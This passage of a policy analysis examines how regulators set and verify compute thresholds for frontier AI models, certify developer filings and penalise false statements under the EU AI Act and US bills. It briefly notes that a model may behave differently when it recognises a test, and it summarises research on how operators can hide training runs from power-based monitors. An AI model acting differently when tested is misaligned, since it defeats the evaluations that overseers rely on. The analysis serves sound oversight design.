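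The two European documents also differ on synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Suppose Larkfield uses an old model with 5 × 10^11 parameters to write 10^13 tokens, keeps the best tenth and publishes none of it. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the job takes 10^25 FLOP, as much as the entire European threshold. The Commission would count all of that computation, including the part used to write the discarded text. Erben and colleagues would leave it out because the text could be reused to train other models, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

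In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". A student with 5 × 10^10 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens needs only 6 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training. Both documents exclude the compute used to train the teacher. But Erben and colleagues would count the compute the teacher uses to produce detailed predictions for the student to copy. If a teacher with 5 × 10^11 parameters did this for every token, it would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP and take the student over the European threshold. The student would remain well below the American threshold, even if its teacher was far above that threshold and the student had inherited much of the teacher's ability.

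The Commission generally treats a company that modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that modified Larkfield's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model could therefore use almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold, without having to notify anyone. If Larkfield hadn't disclosed its compute and the company couldn't estimate it, the limit would drop to a third of 10^25 FLOP, and the same work could require notification. Three companies in succession could also each add 30 percent of the original compute, almost doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider.

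Erben and colleagues would add the original compute to the new compute and make the second company file when it is reasonably certain that the sum will pass the threshold. This would close that loophole, but it would also catch a small firm that makes a trivial change to a very large model. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the final text of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A fixed minimum is easier to certify than a fraction of another company's undisclosed compute.

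### Checking a declared figure

Suppose an official asks Larkfield why it has not filed for its 50,000-chip run, and the company replies that the run will take only 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The company's calculation assumes 3 × 10^13 training tokens, though its engineers plan to use 4 × 10^13. The official estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP from the number of chips, the run's 90-day length and an assumed utilisation of 40 percent. This is 1.7 times the company's figure, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the mismatch does not prove fraud.

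Larkfield could even remove the mismatch by claiming a utilisation of 23 percent, which is poor but within the usual range. The hardware method would then also give 0.9 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot expose a company that falsifies its inputs, and they give a difference of more than tenfold as an example of evidence of non-compliance. That standard is too loose to protect a threshold, because the European and American limits themselves differ by a factor of ten. A smaller mismatch should be a reason to demand records. Logs of the chips' average utilisation and of the data the model processed would show which of Larkfield's numbers was wrong.

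Energy use provides a partly independent check. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws an assumed 1.4 kilowatts, 50,000 chips use about 151 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. If Larkfield had claimed that training would last only 53 days, its electricity bill would be too high to match the claim. The bill would be much less useful for detecting a false utilisation figure, because chips waiting for data still draw power. Energy records are therefore best for confirming how many chips ran and for how long.

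A cloud provider that rents out the chips has better records. It already tracks, for billing and maintenance, which machines a customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected. Tens of thousands of chips kept busy on one fast network for three months are strong evidence of a large training run. Larkfield's rental would appear as 108 million chip-hours. At peak speed, that is at most 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but the true total again depends on utilisation. A closer estimate would require the provider to supply measurements of chip activity and of traffic between chips.

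Getting those records is mainly a legal problem. Erben and colleagues say that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments to cooperate or would have to apply EU law abroad. As a fallback, they suggest that developers could ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it voluntarily. An honest company could then support its figure easily, and the authority could next investigate any company that refused.

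### Finding runs that nobody declared

If a company files nothing, the authority has no declared figure to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes hidden uses of known computing clusters from hidden clusters, which may stand alone or occupy part of a known data centre. Inspectors need to account for what the chips in known clusters are doing and also find any chips in hidden ones.

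When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can help by identifying its customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The provider would record who controls the customer company and what it wants the chips for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a stronger version in which developers notify a government or international body before training, and cloud providers verify the notice before giving access to the chips. This is still a notification regime if the provider only checks that Larkfield has a receipt, but it becomes private licensing if the provider must judge whether Larkfield deserves access. The board also warns that developers can avoid location-based checks by renting chips in another country.

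Customer identification works less well if the developer splits the work among providers. Larkfield could rent 10,000 chips from each of five cloud providers. Each provider would correctly record about 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP, well below the American threshold, and only an authority that combined the five records would see the whole run. Providers would therefore have to report even customers whose use is far below the threshold, along with their ultimate owners, so that a group of shell companies could not hide the total. Splitting also makes training technically harder, because chips that train one model must constantly exchange updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using this as a safeguard, by dividing chips into small groups and limiting the connections between the groups so that joint training becomes too slow. This would work for data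 centres that promise not to train large models, but not for one that has lawfully notified a run.

A developer that owns its data centres has no independent landlord to keep records, so an authority needs a map of large clusters. It could build one from company announcements, chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. Executive Order 14110 required reports only for clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, which was too high a threshold to catch every large run. Larkfield's 50,000 chips have only about half that capacity, and a cluster just below the threshold could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation.

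### Reading the power supply

Two recent preprints suggest that finer electrical measurements could help with company-owned data centres. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication together, so a building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as its pace drifts, but it needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs against a background of declared *inference* (the ordinary use of a finished model to answer requests), and it raised false alarms 1 percent of the time.

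They also simulated eight ways to hide training, and only one worked: varying the work in each cycle by an extreme amount. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training experiments, an operator who used this tactic needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model.

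Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that real AI chips drew while idle, training or doing inference, and fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities alone. When an operator tried to hide training by alternating it with declared inference, a monitor using this model detected all 188 episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if this rate held, a single monitor would produce about 80 false alarms a month.

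The monitor's main weakness is that the operator declares what normal work looks like. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the permitted activities, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault. The inspector would have to supervise that first recording closely. Both methods detect whether training is happening but don't measure how many operations it takes. They could reveal an undeclared run but would not show whether a declared run took 0.9 or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

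An authority can't yet rely on either method, because one has been tested only in simulations and the other on less than a day of recordings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more direct check on a declared run, in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of the computation and compares the results. Chips that securely report their own activity would provide an even stronger check, but experts disagree about whether they are feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for a system that rival governments could trust, and these range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. For now, a national authority would have to rely mostly on contracts, logs and electricity records.

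### A weaker guide to capability

Even an accurate compute figure is useful only to the extent that the authority can infer something about the model from it. In pre-training, more compute is still strongly associated with better prediction of the next token. The relationship is weaker for particular skills. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, and training compute does not include that work.

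A fixed threshold can miss capable models as training methods become more efficient, and catch too many ordinary ones as companies spend more. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates from August 2025 to August 2026. Their confidence intervals across the three dates ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models, so an authority could hardly use the forecast to plan its staffing. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and relying on the Commission's power to designate smaller models that turn out to be unusually capable.

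An early version of SB 1047 would have covered efficient models by including any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. But a developer would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied, and a later version of the bill replaced this test with a minimum training cost. A compute threshold is cruder than a performance test, but an officer can calculate a run's compute before it starts.

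Better training methods also weaken one of the checks on false filings. Because performance usually improves with compute, an authority can estimate how much compute a developer used from its model's test scores. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could identify developers that understated their compute, but it would also flag honest developers that found a more efficient training method.

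## Which facts a developer can certify

A fact is certifiable only if it is definite, the signer can know it when filing, and someone else can check it. Otherwise, punishing someone for a false statement would be unfair or even impossible. An officer can sign for a compute estimate because it is a number that engineers can calculate before the run and an inspector can later compare with chip logs and contracts.

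A statement is definite if two experts with all of the company's records would agree on whether it is true. "Larkfield takes security seriously" is not definite, because the experts could disagree even with those records. "The finished model will score above 80 percent on a biology exam" is definite, and anyone with the model could eventually check it, but nobody knows before training whether it is true. The officer knows whether "I feel confident about this run" is true, but nobody else can check it.

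### Five kinds of statement

Most of what an authority might want to know about a model concerns records, plans, procedures, test results or judgments about risk. An officer can certify something about each of these, but much less about judgments than the authority would like.

| Kind | The officer can certify | The officer should not certify | Why not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | "We trained the model on 50,000 H100 chips." | "We used industry-standard hardware." | Not definite |
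| Plans | "Our board has approved use by up to 200 engineers." | "No more than 200 engineers will ever use the model." | Nobody can know it yet |
| Procedures | "We reviewed every account with access to the model." | "We have taken every reasonable step to prevent theft." | Experts could disagree |
| Test results | "The model solved none of the 40 tasks in this test." | "The model cannot carry out a cyberattack." | The test does not prove it |
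| Judgments | "Our risk committee voted four to one for internal use." | "The model is safe for internal use." | Not definite, and nobody can fully check it |

Suppose Larkfield has finished its 50,000-chip run and wants its engineers to start using the model. With dates and evidence added, the five good sentences make a complete filing. (The test in it is as fictional as the company.)

Suppose a developer called Larkfield files a notification of first internal use on 14 June 2027, making five statements with the evidence for each in brackets. (1) Larkfield trained the model L4 on 50,000 H100 chips from 1 March to 29 May 2027, and its engineers estimate the training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (data-centre lease, chip logs, calculation). (2) On 10 June the board approved use of L4 by up to 200 Larkfield engineers, starting on 28 June (board minutes). (3) On 3 June security staff reviewed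 every account with access to L4's parameters and closed 14 of them (access log). (4) From 1 to 8 June staff gave L4 version 2 of the Harrow test, which has 40 hacking tasks. L4 had one attempt at each task, with its safeguards switched off, and solved none. Staff have not given L4 this test at any other time (full transcripts). (5) On 9 June the risk committee voted four to one to approve internal use (the majority's reasons and the dissent, both attached). The chief technology officer signs the notification under the sentence "I have read this evidence, and the five statements are true."

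The second statement reports a decision the board has already made about the future, so it stays true even if the board later changes its mind. In the fifth, which concerns risk, the officer certifies only that a committee met and voted, and leaves it to the authority to decide whether the majority or the dissenter had the better argument.

With these rewordings, an officer could truthfully certify procedures that accomplish little, such as review by a committee that approves everything or a security review that would not stop a competent thief. An authority that wants effective procedures has to specify which ones it expects.

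A filing made before training would contain less. Larkfield could report its lease, its planned run and its security reviews, but it could report test results only for earlier models or small trial versions, because the model the authority cares about would not exist yet.

### A test result is not a missing capability

The fourth statement is the easiest to misread. If L4 solved none of 40 tasks, an official may conclude that it cannot hack. But suppose the model succeeds on average in one attempt out of twenty. It would still fail 40 attempts in a row with a probability of 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. A criminal who could make 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95^100, which is more than 99 percent. (Both figures assume that the attempts are independent.)

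More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but a larger one would remain because someone may find a better way to phrase the task, connect the model to new software or train it further. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Later results could disprove the claim that L4 cannot hack, since that claim covers everything anyone might do with the model, but they could not change the fact that L4 solved none of these tasks in June.

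An officer can certify a test result only if it comes with enough detail about how the test was run, because the same model can score very differently with its safeguards on or off, or with one attempt instead of ten. The officer also has to certify that the list of results is complete. Otherwise, a developer could run the test five times and report only the most reassuring score without stating anything false.

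### SB 1047 and the untrained model

Early drafts of California's SB 1047 allowed developers to certify the kind of claim that Larkfield leaves out of its filing. Under the 8 April 2024 version (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024), a developer had to determine, before training a model covered by the bill, whether it could make a *positive safety determination*. To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

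A developer that reached this conclusion had to certify it under penalty of perjury and state the basis for the conclusion. In return, the developer was exempt from many of the bill's other duties, such as writing a safety protocol, being able to shut the model down, and certifying compliance every year.

A hazardous capability was one that could be used to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar severity. The harm had to be significantly harder to cause without such a model. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

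This claim does badly on all three conditions. Experts could disagree about what is "significantly more difficult", and no ordinary test measures damage in dollars. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, records that even the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, considered the $500 million figure extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. The signer could not know what an untrained model would be able to do. An outsider could hardly confirm the certificate, but might eventually disprove it by demonstrating the capability.

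A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB-1047 put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they would have to test a model before declaring it safe but could not train it for testing until they had made the declaration. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder, made a similar complaint in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

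### The sponsors' reply

The Senate committee's staff answered that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make the safety determination, and if it could not, it could still train the model with the required safeguards in place. This resolves the catch-22, but the staff expected most developers to be unable to make the determination, so even the bill's supporters thought few could use the certificate before training.

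The standard was also lower than a guarantee. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, explained in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that developers would have to take reasonable steps, since reducing risk to zero was impossible. He wanted them to focus on dangers well beyond those people could already create with tools such as Google. By 5 June, the draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) called the arrangement a *limited duty exemption*. A developer qualified if it could give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, which the bill specified did not mean full or practical certainty.

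Both drafts also let a developer rely on comparison. The new model qualified if it would be no more generally capable than either a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or another model that already had the exemption. The April draft also required lower scores on the relevant benchmarks. Comparison was the sponsors' best answer because it replaced a question about every possible misuse with one that engineers can at least estimate. If an exempt model scored 75 on a general test, and Larkfield used trial runs to predict that its new model would score 60, give or take 3, an officer could certify that forecast and attach the data.

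But few companies spend $100 million on a model they expect to be weaker than an existing one. The comparison also relies on general capability, while the danger lies in particular skills, which Wiener himself told the Senate committee are harder to predict. A model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at designing a pathogen. And if the developer of the first exempt model made a mistake, the mistake would carry over to every later exemption that relied on the comparison.

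Opponents had also warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied in a 2024 letter to two investment firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury requires an intentional lie: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agrees, noting that under California law the person must have known the statement was false.

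Wiener was right about the law, but because an honest mistake carries no penalty, the certificate would have achieved little. The threat of perjury would not restrain an officer who is sincerely too optimistic. That officer would sign and gain the exemption, while a more careful competitor would decline and take on all the duties.

The April draft made this worse because only developers without a safety determination had to test the finished model for hazardous capabilities. A developer that had wrongly cleared its model in advance could skip the test most likely to expose the mistake. It would still count as compliant if it reported a good-faith error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. But it might not discover the error in that time.

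To guard against carelessness, the draft barred a developer from relying on an "unreasonable" determination, including one that ignored a risk or testing weakness that another developer or a recognised testing body had identified by the time of release. This was a sensible rule for deciding when a developer may keep its exemption. But it could not make the original statement certifiable, because an officer who signs before training cannot know what other laboratories will discover in the following months.

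### Why the exemption went, and what was left

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee's staff wrote that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing, and quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 objection. They added that completely exempting some models above the compute threshold made little sense because the bill treated all such models as inherently risky.

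The second reason matters because the bill already offered a way around the timing problem. A developer that could not claim the exemption before training could test the model afterward and claim it then. The April draft would have required the developer to submit the basis for its conclusion, along with the testing method and results. If timing had been the only problem, legislators could have removed the early route and kept the later one, but they removed both.

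The problem would have remained even after training. House Science Committee Democrats wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations SB 1047 depended on were "significantly underdeveloped". A developer with a finished model could have certified its scores, but would still have had to judge what they meant.

The California Legislature's text of 3 July no longer contained the exemption but still required certification under penalty of perjury. A developer had to certify its compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model and then every year, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certificate. That officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the documents they had read, the tests that supported the certificate and any outsiders they had relied on. An officer can know these facts, and an investigator could compare them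 with emails and meeting records.

The penalty of perjury then disappeared as well. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains an unofficial copy of a late version of the bill. In that version, the certificate became a "statement of compliance" addressed to the state's Attorney General. A senior officer still had to sign it and describe the verification. The first statement was due within 30 days of using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so it also covered internal deployment. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the procedure.

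The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024 would still have required a named officer to sign a statement of the developer's compliance, though no longer under penalty of perjury. The statement mixed facts with judgments. It had to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the harms that the model might cause, and compliance meant having taken "reasonable care", a legal conclusion that a court might not share. A better form would have had the officer certify only the verification and the test records, with the assessment attached as the company's opinion.

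### Arguing against the threshold in Europe

The European AI Act separates a model's compute figure from the provider's opinion of its risk. Under the current text of Article 52 published by the European Commission, a provider notifying the Commission of a model's compute may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk. An overconfident provider gains nothing from this argument unless the Commission accepts it, whereas in California a developer could have claimed the exemption by certifying its own conclusion.

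The provider may present the argument "with its notification", but the notification for a planned run is usually due before training, when the characteristics that matter most do not yet exist. Larkfield could explain that it will leave biology papers and computer code out of the training text, and it could attach scores from small trial models. But the exclusion would still be only a plan and the scores would describe different models, so the Commission would have to guess how the full model will turn out.

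A provider just above the threshold has a better chance. Article 51 connects systemic risk with the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could point out that the leading developers use at least ten times as much compute. Like the same comparison in California, this does not show whether a generally weaker model might have one dangerous skill.

Article 52 doesn't clearly allow the obvious remedy, which is to let a provider notify early and argue later, once it has test results. A provider can request reassessment if its model was designated on the Commission's own initiative, but there is no equivalent provision for a provider that notified on time and made an argument that failed. The Commission might agree to look at new evidence, but on this wording a provider that notified early has a weaker claim to reassessment than one that never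 notified and had its model designated.

### The duty to correct a filing

A filing can go out of date even if every fact in it is certifiable. Until July, the drafts of SB 1047 gave a developer that changed its safety protocol ten business days to send the state a new copy. The late version allowed 30 days and required a new copy only for material changes. It had no rule for correcting the officer's statement, so a mistake there could have stood until the next yearly filing.

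For a training run, it matters a great deal whether the developer has ten business days or 30 days to correct its filing. Suppose Larkfield declared before its run that training would take 80 to 100 days, and on day 85 its managers decide to continue to day 130. With a limit of ten business days, the company must report the change by day 99, just before the run exceeds the declared range. With 30 days, the authority might not hear until day 115. The simplest rule would require a correction within ten business days of the decision, and in any case before the run goes beyond what the filing declared. Because Larkfield declared a range, it would not have to file anything if training took 92 days instead of 90.

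Test results need a different rule, because an old result can remain true and still mislead. If Larkfield's engineers connect L4 to better software in September and the model then solves 11 of the 40 hacking tasks, June's score of zero is still accurate, but an official who relies on it will badly underestimate the model. The duty to correct should therefore cover new results on any test in the filing. The original filing could name the score that triggers an update, such as five tasks out of 40, so that the officer knows when the duty applies and doesn't have to file again after every experiment.

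A correction should be added to the original filing without replacing it, because the original is the evidence of what the officer vouched for and when. The law also has to limit how much protection a correction gives, since officers will put off corrections if every one risks punishment, but if every correction excuses the original falsehood, a company can file a low figure and amend it only when a technician complains. The April draft's protection for good-faith errors was a reasonable compromise, but it should have excluded companies that already knew of the error and waited for someone else to report it.

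## Penalties for false certification

The same false figure in a filing can result from a lie, recklessness or an honest mistake. Suppose Larkfield declares 87 days of training on its 100,000 chips and then trains for 145. If the officer saw the 145-day schedule before signing, the filing is a knowing lie. If the officer received an email headed "revised schedule" and signed without opening it, lawyers call this recklessness, which means ignoring an obvious risk of being wrong. If an engineer copied the number from an old plan and a sensible check missed it, it may be an honest mistake. A filing can also mislead without saying anything untrue, for example by correctly giving the length of Larkfield's lease as 87 days but leaving out a second lease on the same chips for the next 58.

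### What each law punishes

The table shows whether each law penalizes these four cases. Its last row is the general US false-statements law, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which applies to any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction.

| Law and document | Knowing lie | Reckless signing | Honest mistake | True but misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Only if careless | Yes |
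| RAISE Act, statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Only if careless | Yes |
| RAISE Act, disclosure statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| H.R. 9925, report on a model | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes, if knowing |
| H.R. 9925, disclosure statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Yes | Yes | Only if careless | Yes, in answer to a request for information |
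| US false-statements law | Yes, if wilful | Rarely | No | Only as concealment |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law excuses a statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so an officer who sincerely believed an unchecked claim would have no excuse. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) uses the same wording. Neither prohibition is limited to official filings, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could also break the law.

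But both clauses apply mainly to statements about risk, which are the hardest to prove false. A lie about the number of chips would violate them only if it also misled people about catastrophic risk. Both states prohibit false statements by every frontier developer but fine only the large ones, so a developer with revenue of $400 million could break the rule without being fined under either Act.

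H.R. 9925 covers more subjects but requires a more culpable state of mind. In its report on a model, a developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression about anything the report must cover, even the release date. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith. This excuse adds little, because someone who knows that a statement is inaccurate can rarely make it in good faith. The ban does not cover the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. A lie in one might still break the general false-statements law, since the summaries go to a federal department.

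The federal bill sets a penalty of $10,000 for each day of noncompliance if a company gives false information in its disclosure statement, which lists its owners, offices and contacts. The text does not mention knowledge or carelessness. New York's penalty for the same kind of error is $1,000 a day. A company that forgot to list a shareholder from four years ago would be liable under either text, while one that recklessly misdescribed its model's dangers might not be liable under the federal bill.

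Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The article expressly covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A false notification would instead count as a breach of the duty to notify in Article 52. If a notification were misleading only because of what it omitted, the Commission would have to show that Article 52 required the missing information.

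Section 1001 applies only to people who act "knowingly and willfully", although courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoided the truth as having known it. Half-truths are also hard to prosecute. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a similar law on false statements to financial institutions does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 separately punishes concealment of a material fact, but prosecutors generally must show that the person had a duty to disclose it. A well-designed form can avoid much of this difficulty. If it requires filers to report "every lease on these chips", Larkfield's answer of 87 days is plainly false.

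### Should the standard depend on the fact?

New York and H.R. 9925 are stricter about names and addresses than about risk, with good reason. A company can look up its own address, so a wrong one nearly always shows that nobody checked, and proving what the officer knew would take far more effort than the error warrants. But some experts will be sincerely wrong about risk, and penalties would mostly punish them for bad luck.

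The two texts apply this principle to poorly chosen facts. A strict rule suits chip counts, sites and past training compute well, but neither text requires companies to file them. The list of owners is less suitable than it looks, because someone may hold 5 percent of a company through several funds, and the company may have trouble tracing who held that stake years ago.

A better rule would be strict about records, require a reasonable basis for forecasts, and punish an opinion only if the officer did not hold it or hid evidence against it. Larkfield would be liable for any error in the number of leased chips it reported, but liable for a wrong training forecast only if its engineers had no good grounds for the figure. The form would have to mark which answers are records. Otherwise a cautious lawyer would change "we leased 100,000 chips" to "we estimate that we leased about 100,000 chips"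 so that the looser standard for forecasts applied.

Strict liability is also easier to accept if the company can correct an honest error before it has to pay. One California law on claims to a state board, reproduced in CDTFA's *Laws, Regulations, and Annotations*, requires the board to issue a notice to comply first if a false statement was not knowing, wilful or intentional. New York's daily fine may work similarly, because it applies to the days on which a company "fails to correct false information". The federal bill counts days of noncompliance, which could start on the day of filing, before anyone has noticed the mistake.

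### When lying pays

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a founding paper in the economics of law enforcement, treats offenders as people who compare what they gain with what they expect to lose. As in Larkfield's case, a lie pays when the gain *G* exceeds the chance of punishment *p* times the fine *F*, so the break-even chance is:

*p* = *G* / *F*

If the gain from a false certification is larger than the fine, even the certainty of being fined will not deter a company that cares only about money.

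Brackwell, another invented company, has a turnover of $50 billion a year, or about $960 million a week. It has a new model ready but needs another week to finish an assessment of catastrophic risk. If it falsely reports that the assessment is complete, it can release the model a week early and gain about 1 percent of a week's turnover, or $9.6 million. The table compares this gain with the largest fine each law allows, counting one euro as one dollar.

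| Legal maximum | Largest fine | Break-even chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None; the lie always pays |
| RAISE Act, second or later violation | $3 million | None; the lie always pays |
| H.R. 9925, violation lasting 180 days | $180 million | 5.3 percent |
| Article 101, 3 percent of turnover | $1.5 billion | 0.64 percent |

Brackwell would still come out $8.6 million ahead if it were certain to face one SB 53 fine. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) also sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation. A prosecutor might count several violations in one report, but it would take ten, each fined $1 million, to exceed Brackwell's gain. If the chance of punishment were one in ten, it would take more than 96 for the expected fines to exceed the gain.

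Both states considered higher fines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that California's legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception to answer opponents. According to Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), the original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the legislature replaced that text. A $10 million fine would have deterred Brackwell only if the chance of punishment exceeded 96 percent, and a $30 million fine only if it exceeded 32 percent.

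The maximum federal penalty depends on whether a false report counts as a continuing violation. H.R. 9925 allows up to $1 million per violation and treats each day that a violation continues as a separate one. The government would argue that a false report on a company's website misleads readers every day until the company corrects it. Brackwell would answer that it made the statement once, on the day it published the report. If the court agreed with Brackwell, the maximum would fall from $180 million to $1 million, and lying would be profitable. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence stating that a false report remains a violation until the developer corrects it.

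These fines are also legal maximums, and courts often impose less. The probability *p* is the chance that someone discovers the lie, the authority decides to sue, and it wins. If the chance that someone discovers Brackwell's lie is 30 percent, the chance that the government then sues is 50 percent, and its chance of winning is 60 percent, *p* is 9 percent. This is enough to deter the lie if the court imposes the full $180 million. If the court imposes a fifth of that, $36 million, the break-even chance rises to about 27 percent, so lying is profitable on average. A fifth of the European maximum, $300 million, would still deter the lie because its break-even chance is 3.2 percent.

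A week's lead might be worth more, perhaps $100 million, if a rival was about to launch a similar model. Honesty would then be more profitable for Brackwell only if it expected more than a 56 percent chance of the full federal fine, or more than a 6.7 percent chance of the full European one. A fine based on turnover grows with the company, as the value of an early release usually does. It is less effective against a well-funded laboratory with few customers, so Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with $100 million in turnover and the same $9.6 million at stake, the break-even chance would be 64 percent.

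Taking back the profit helps when the fine is small. If a company that loses in court must give up *G* as well as pay *F*, it keeps the gain only when it escapes punishment, and the break-even chance of punishment becomes *G* / (*G* + *F*). For Brackwell, an SB 53 fine of $1 million would then deter the lie only if the chance of punishment were above 91 percent, so a company that expected to escape one time in ten would still lie.

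### Paying less for owning up

Under Becker's model, a company that has already lied has no reason to confess. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an authority can encourage confession without weakening deterrence if it sets a fixed penalty for confessing slightly below the expected fine for staying silent.

Suppose Brackwell has released its model early and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of paying $180 million. Silence costs it $18 million on average. If the law lets it confess and pay $17 million, it will confess, and the authority gets the truth without an investigation. Brackwell still has no reason to lie in the first place, because the $17 million is more than its $9.6 million gain. But if the reduced penalty were only $5 million, Brackwell could lie, release early, confess the next day and keep $4.6 million.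 For a deliberate lie, the reduced penalty *R* must therefore lie between the gain and the expected fine:

*G* < *R* < *pF*

No such penalty exists if *pF* is smaller than *G*, so a confession discount cannot make SB 53's $1 million fine an effective deterrent. The authority may also have only rough estimates of *G* and *p*, and *p* can change suddenly. Once Brackwell hears that an engineer who knows about the lie has resigned, it may put the chance of punishment at 60 percent and confess to avoid an expected fine of $108 million. The discount should therefore shrink with time and end when the authority or anyone else raises the matter with the company.

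A company that makes an honest mistake wasn't trying to gain from it, so the penalty can be close to zero if the company corrects it promptly. If daily fines under H.R. 9925 do run until correction, they already encourage prompt correction, since each day of delay could add as much as $1 million. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and H.R. 9925 do not include a fixed reduction for companies that confess. A court may take a confession into account, but a company can't count on that when deciding whether to confess.

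### The officer who signs

The model treats the company as one person, but the officer who signs has separate interests. An officer who expects a promotion for releasing on time may care little about a fine that shareholders will pay. Personal liability gives that officer more reason to certify truthfully. The possibility of prison is a stronger deterrent than a personal fine, which the company can pay on the officer's behalf.

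Fines for false statements fall on the developer under SB 53, the RAISE Act and H.R. 9925, and on the provider in Europe. Officers still face some personal risk under other laws. An officer who wilfully lied in a federal filing could face up to five years in prison under Section 1001. New York's penal law also makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information. The RAISE Act leaves such laws in place (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026).

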